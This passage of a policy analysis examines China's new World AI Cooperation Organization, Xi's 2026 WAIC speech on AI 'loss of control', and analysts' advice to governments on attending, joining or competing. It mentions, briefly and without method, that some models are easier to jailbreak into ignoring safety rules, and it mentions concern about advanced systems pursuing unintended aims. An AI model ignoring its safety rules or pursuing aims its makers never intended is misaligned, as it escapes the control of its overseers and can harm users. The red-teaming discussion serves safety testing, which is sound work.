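China's planning agency also released two documents at the conference. Tanner and colleagues describe one as a plan for AI cooperation in eight areas and the other as a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries. The New Delhi summit had produced a similar collection five months earlier.

According to the ministry's summary of the speech, Xi recognised the "important role" of the United Nations, a weaker phrase than "main channel" in the 2024 and 2025 texts. A summary is weak evidence of a policy change, and the agreement commits WAICO to working with the UN. But Beijing now has its own organisation to promote and may feel less need to put the UN first.

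### A counterweight, and to what

The briefing that participants received before the Brookings discussion states, without attributing the claim to anyone else, that China has ambitions to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. It does not say what this structure would be an alternative to.

Kendra Schaefer leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China. In *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Schaefer describes WAICO as both a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI and a way of steering developing countries towards Chinese chips, models and software. In Schaefer's view, Xi is betting that a body in Shanghai will appeal to governments that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere. Schaefer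 thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, which have not done especially well, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign before believing that it is gaining real support.

Membership has grown since then but has not become much broader. The eight additional states SESEC names include no G7 or EU member. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand WAICO greatly, mostly with countries from the Global South. That expansion would still not meet Schaefer's condition.

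Thome, writing for Jamestown, also treats future membership as a measure of Chinese influence and notes how little anyone yet knows about WAICO. For Thome, the 2026 conference shows Beijing's growing confidence in offering the world a non-Western order. Thome suggests that the offer is succeeding, citing organisers' figures that show the conference's online audience rising from about 253 million in 2020 to more than 2 billion in 2024. But those figures stop two years before WAICO existed, and a large audience for a technology fair is poor evidence of support for China's ideas about governance.

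The Asia Society, a New York institution that studies US-Asian relations, has made the fullest attempt to weigh competition against cooperation. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Alvin Wang Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes what they saw and heard at the conference. Graylin, a technology specialist at the society, sets out two readings of WAICO. On the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding, and the absence of the big Western democracies is deliberate. On the complementary reading, WAICO's plans for training, computing power and data closely match a Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed, so the two could work together.

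Graylin concludes that the competitive reading is right about China's intentions and the complementary one is right about what WAICO would do. The second claim is easier to defend. Any state can join, so the absence of Western governments reflects their own choices as well as China's. Guterres treated the new body as compatible with the UN. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called it a "natural development" of the governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023, and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. China's state news agency had good reason to choose his warmest words, but his presence at the signing makes it hard to describe WAICO as a revolt against the UN.

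Graylin advises Western governments to engage with WAICO. They could seek observer status, take part in technical work on evaluating AI systems, and connect its programmes to the proposed UN fund. He argues that a boycott would leave China in charge of helping developing countries with AI just when the UN has made that a priority. Observer status is not yet available, because only the Council can admit observers and it cannot do so until the agreement is in force.

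Graylin also wants Washington to test China's interest in practical cooperation. Several people he met in Shanghai supported an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency. He suggests shared terms for reporting AI incidents, test results that both countries recognise, and a conditional trial in which Washington would remove a few Chinese firms from its restriction lists. He cites the 1972 agreement on naval incidents, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries. He accepts that such offers are easy for Beijing to make, but thinks they would be worth having if they gave each side new ways to check on the other. His main doubt is whether anyone in Washington could negotiate such an arrangement and keep political support for it.

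The Brookings participants' remarks give reasons to doubt some participants' fear that WAICO and Pax Silica will split governments and companies into two camps. Participants questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan, and reported that many of its signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models. Several firms were already turning to Chinese models or mixing them with American ones. Kazakhstan has joined both groups, and its president told the Shanghai audience that WAICO could become a leading international institution.

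### Open models as an argument for Chinese leadership

Chatham House argues that China's attempts to lead on AI governance would fail without its models, because a government whose companies and universities build on Chinese models will pay more attention to Chinese ideas about rules. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful open model that was much cheaper to run than the leading American systems.

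That is plausible, but Chatham House does not name a government that joined WAICO for this reason. Open models may even reduce the incentive to join, because a country can download them without becoming a member or agreeing with Beijing. The link between open models and membership would be stronger if WAICO also offered its members extra help, such as computing power or engineers to adapt the models.

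China may also close off some of its models. Chatham House cites reports that officials have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to restrict access, though he thought they might not yet know of the plans. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who wrote for the same Asia Society collection, considers a blanket ban unlikely. She sees openness as a long-term strategy that Beijing adopted partly in response to American sanctions, and that includes sharing expertise and infrastructure as well as models. Schaefer agrees that Xi is not ready to give up open source, but expects stricter testing before Chinese companies may release a model. Restrictions on the best models would hurt China's standing with the countries it is courting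 more than any weakness in WAICO's rules would.

### Xi on losing control of AI

Xi's speech came closest to the original subject of the AI summits when he discussed safety. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, points out in the DigiChina collection that he spoke of "loss of control" (*shikong*). It was his first known use of the phrase specifically about AI. The 2025 Action Plan had not mentioned this danger.

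Arcesati is cautious about what Xi meant, because the familiar Chinese demand for "controllable" AI can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might show concern about flaws in the models themselves. Arcesati does not think this is enough to show that China's leaders share many safety researchers' worry that an advanced system could pursue aims its makers never intended.

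Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, gives more weight to where the safety passage came in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end or mention it in passing, but Xi made it his second main point. Lu thinks the change came because Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones, so Beijing must now engage with other countries' fears if it wants them to accept its leadership. She leaves open whether action will follow, but sees a possible opportunity for talks with Washington.

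Two contributors to the Asia Society collection left the same conference with different impressions. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking and describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that test advanced models. Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still mostly means control of information, and found that the laboratories generally treat it as a compliance matter. Chatham House says more bluntly that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies.

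Triolo and Graylin may both be right, because they were describing different groups of people. Researchers and testing institutes are taking severe risks more seriously, but they do not run the companies that build the models. Triolo himself notes little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most capable of the testers, can legally demand access to a company's model before release. Until someone in China has that power and uses it, Xi's words are better evidence of what Beijing wants to discuss abroad than of what it requires at home.

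The first conflict over rules may concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America sat in on smaller forums at the conference where speakers asked whether agents should have legal liability and which standards should apply when agents from different countries deal with each other. China's internet regulator issued an initiative on the subject, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the United States and China might split over such standards. If they did, WAICO's mandate to align its members' technical standards would matter much more than 5,000 training places.

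## What analysts advise governments to do

Governments outside China must decide whether their officials and experts should attend WAIC, whether to join or observe WAICO, and how much effort to put into other forums. Most of the published advice concerns other forums. A few analysts discuss WAICO membership, and hardly any discuss attendance at WAIC, although that decision is the easiest of the three to reverse.

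### Attending the conference

The main worry about attending is that foreign guests lend legitimacy to China's ideas. Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, comes closest to this argument in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of short expert comments from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia. Caster argues that institutions not only announce principles but also bring governments together, train officials and build lasting networks, which gradually shapes what people accept as good practice. He is writing about WAICO, but the argument applies to the conference too, since a visiting minister on stage in Shanghai helps China present its ideas as widely shared.

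Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), both of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, offer a reply in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They believe Beijing gains diplomatic credit even from engagement that is mostly for show. If so, staying away does not deny it the benefit. They are writing about multilateral forums in general and mention WAIC only in passing, but their point fits the conference well. So many governments sent representatives in 2026 that a few more Western absences would hardly have made China look isolated.

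Governments can also choose whom to send. A minister gives the hosts more prestige than a safety researcher does, but the researcher will probably learn more. Much of what Graylin and his Asia Society colleagues reported about how Chinese regulators and laboratories understand "safety" came from conversations at the conference. By sending experts but few ministers, governments could still learn most of what they would from attending while giving the hosts little prestige.

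### Joining or observing WAICO

Joining WAICO is a bigger step, and the CEIAS contributors disagree about what it would mean. Caster sees WAICO as part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions that make state control of AI and information seem normal. On this view, its members can promote Chinese positions in more influential forums, so it can succeed without replacing existing bodies. Caster adds that China also works selectively within the present system, preferring UN processes dominated by states to those, such as the Internet Governance Forum, that give companies and civil society a larger role.

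Caster calls Serbia's decision to become a founding member a "wake-up call", because a European state has given early legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based rules. He advises European governments to watch which states follow. Georgia had already signed by the time the collection appeared in August.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks treating WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body may be the wrong starting point. On the evidence so far, she sees it as a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. It could still give Beijing more partners, a standing group of supporters at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI. She thinks Chinese norms are more likely to spread through infrastructure and models than through documents.

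Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, says little about WAICO itself. She sees a commercial strategy to make Chinese open-weight models the global default, but one with a weakness, because nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone may download. Fierce competition is also already squeezing Chinese companies' margins. If she is right, WAICO's members may have to ask how long Chinese companies can afford to keep supplying them with such cheap models.

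Caster's argument suggests that Europe should watch who the members are. Blablová's suggests that it matters more which models and data centres those members buy, and that a country could adopt Chinese technology and standards without joining.

Blablová also sees a possible benefit in WAICO, which could make widely used models safer if it encouraged rigorous testing. Studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to "jailbreak", or get to ignore their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. Western observers could press for such testing from inside the organisation, which strengthens Graylin's case for having them. Caster's objection about legitimacy still applies to observers, though less strongly than to full members.

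For most Western governments, observing looks better than joining. A full member would pay contributions and could be outvoted by the others. An observer could follow the technical work and would presumably take on few of these obligations. Joining has more to offer a developing country that needs training and equipment. It could still work with Europe and the United States, as Basu thought many members would want to and as Kazakhstan already does.

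### Competing over rules and standards

Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take an active part in multilateral AI forums and technical standards bodies. They believe Beijing treats AI governance as a tool of statecraft, and its rules would help Chinese companies abroad and protect Communist Party rule at home. Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the standards organisations ISO and IEC in 2025, many on AI and the internet, and Chinese organisations tried to lead work on 285 international standards. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that some of this activity may be meant to inflate the numbers.

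The analysts cite a Chinese standard on training data as an example of the danger to American companies. Developers must sample 4,000 items from each source and reject the source if more than five per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. If other countries adopted similar rules, Chinese models would already comply. An American company would have to build a separate version, leave those markets, or suppress answers that Beijing dislikes and accept the damage to its reputation.

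The essay does not name a foreign government that has copied this rule. Its nearest examples are China's joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and work to translate Chinese standards for use in Southeast Asia. The threat is plausible, but so far the essay has better evidence that China is promoting its approach than that other countries are accepting it.

Wong and Fedasiuk advise Washington and the leading AI companies to look for common ground with Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada and India. American officials have often seen multilateral forums as a restraint on sovereignty and innovation, but Wong and Fedasiuk argue that if the United States stays out, other countries will choose between Chinese and European rules, neither of which suits American companies. Participants in the Brookings discussion also thought American engagement would help any forum. A harder problem is that Americans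 have not agreed on what they want other countries to do with AI, as Wong and Fedasiuk admit, so an American delegation could object to Chinese proposals but would have little to offer in their place.

### Making a better offer

In *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, Thibaut (2026) advises democracies not to "counter" China forum by forum. The Digital Silk Road is the technology side of China's overseas infrastructure programme. Thibaut thinks China pursues it because Chinese technology companies have spare capacity and limited access to rich markets, and because Beijing wants a digital order that puts government control above individual rights.

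Chinese companies often sell networks, data centres, software and advice on rules as a package. Once a country has bought one part, the other parts work best with it, and changing supplier becomes expensive. Opposing China in meetings would do little to change this. Thibaut therefore wants democracies to offer developing countries finance, cloud services, local AI tools and long-term training, without tying them to particular hardware. Thibaut also wants diplomats to talk about farming, health and economic growth, which matter more to these governments than "safety" or "democratic values" alone.

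Thibaut still wants democracies to coordinate in international forums, and judges each by how developing countries are likely to see it:

| Forum | Thibaut's assessment |
|---|---|
| UNESCO, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI | Worth strengthening, though some developing countries have seen working with the OECD as taking sides |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A good place to propose joint resolutions with developing countries |
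| G20 | Gaining favour with developing countries after leadership by Brazil, South Africa and India |
| International Telecommunication Union | Contested; democracies should counter Chinese influence there |
| Hiroshima AI Process, begun by the G7 | Several developing countries doubt that it welcomes their views |
| RightsCon, a digital rights conference | Attracts few officials from developing countries |

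The report's executive summary names neither WAIC nor the AI summits among these venues. Omitting the summits is more surprising, because the New Delhi meeting that same month covered the development themes that Thibaut recommends.

Cronin and Lai of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, want a larger and more American programme. In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, written shortly after WAIC 2026, they describe WAICO as the diplomatic side of a Chinese effort to export everything from chips to training, which they think would leave other countries dependent on Chinese companies and open to pressure from Beijing. The phrase "tech trap" adapts the older charge that Chinese infrastructure loans created a debt trap.

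They propose making AI Spark, an American initiative still taking shape, the centre of US AI diplomacy. It would offer trusted partners the whole range of AI technology, including chips, data centres, energy, software and help with regulation. A new AI Stack Development Fund would help pay for it, and Southeast Asia would be among the first regions to benefit. They consider this urgent because Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that China's lag in advanced models shrank from about nine months to four or five in little more than a year.

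A complete American package could also make it hard for buyers to switch suppliers. Cronin and Lai say they aim to help countries develop their own capabilities and to give them a real choice, with allies such as Japan and South Korea supplying some of the technology. But this is only a stated intention, and the switching costs that Thibaut describes would apply to American equipment too. Thibaut's condition that partners should not depend on particular hardware is a better safeguard, although it may appeal less to the American companies that would have to supply the equipment.

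Neither proposal requires a developing country to leave WAICO. Cronin and Lai mention Indonesia's quick support for the organisation but still want to compete for influence in the region. This seems sensible, because a government that joined for practical help will probably accept more help from elsewhere if the terms are good.

### Talking to Beijing directly

Singer (2026), a fellow at Carnegie, published the commentary *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* the day before President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Singer advised the two governments to start with a narrow discussion of how to test AI models for extreme risks. He suggested that they compare ways to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but withhold specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger and their methods for extracting sensitive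 data from models. He also recommended that American AI companies help officials decide what to withhold.

This advice assumes that China has become more serious about safety. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Since then, the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of the American company Anthropic said the results resembled his company's. Singer still rejected any deal that would trade advanced chips for Chinese safety promises.

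Talks between the United States and China leave out most of the countries that attend WAIC and the summits. Singer accepts that some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, will need action around the world, but argues that the two countries must lay the foundation first. This is reasonable for testing methods, since most of the strongest models come from these two countries. But Singer does not explain how other governments would join later, or why they should accept methods they had no part in choosing. The AI summits or the UN dialogue could give them a say.

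### What governments did in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the United States hosted the G20's innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) reports that the ministers agreed on a text covering innovation policy, jobs and opportunity, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. They also adopted the Carolina Principles, which call for investment in research and the trusted adoption of new technology. The principles favour existing rules for each sector, with new regulation only where a technology raises new questions, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

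China agreed to the statement. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua attended, met the head of the American delegation and quoted Xi's speech at WAIC. Jiang also supported the UN as the "main channel" for setting AI standards, which makes it less likely that Beijing dropped that position when it founded WAICO. Jiang's visit shows that a government can promote its own position at a competitor's meeting, which supports the case for Western officials going to Shanghai.

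The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the G20 statement as the start of an American answer to WAICO. That is hard to accept, because China is a party to the statement and shared principles do not provide any country with training or equipment. The meeting is better evidence for Wong and Fedasiuk's argument, since the United States got wording it liked by taking part. But the United States also hosted the meeting, so the result is little indication of whether it would work as hard in a forum led by others.

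The Trump-Xi meetings followed Singer's advice more closely. After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a China-US AI Dialogue, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer had proposed something very similar in May.

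The arrangements still lack detail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump's position also limits what the talks can achieve. On the eve of the September announcements, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Naharnet.

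The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. A Russian-language Xinhua report quotes Xi as calling for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This commitment is more specific than anything in the Shanghai Declaration or the Action Plan, but the AsiaOne report mentions no way to check it and no result on testing models. Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, so it was not offering the exchange of chips for safety that Singer had warned against.

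Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariffs and the trade truce as unfinished business. With the other G20 leaders present, the summit would also be a convenient place to discuss whether any other country will receive the AI incident alerts.
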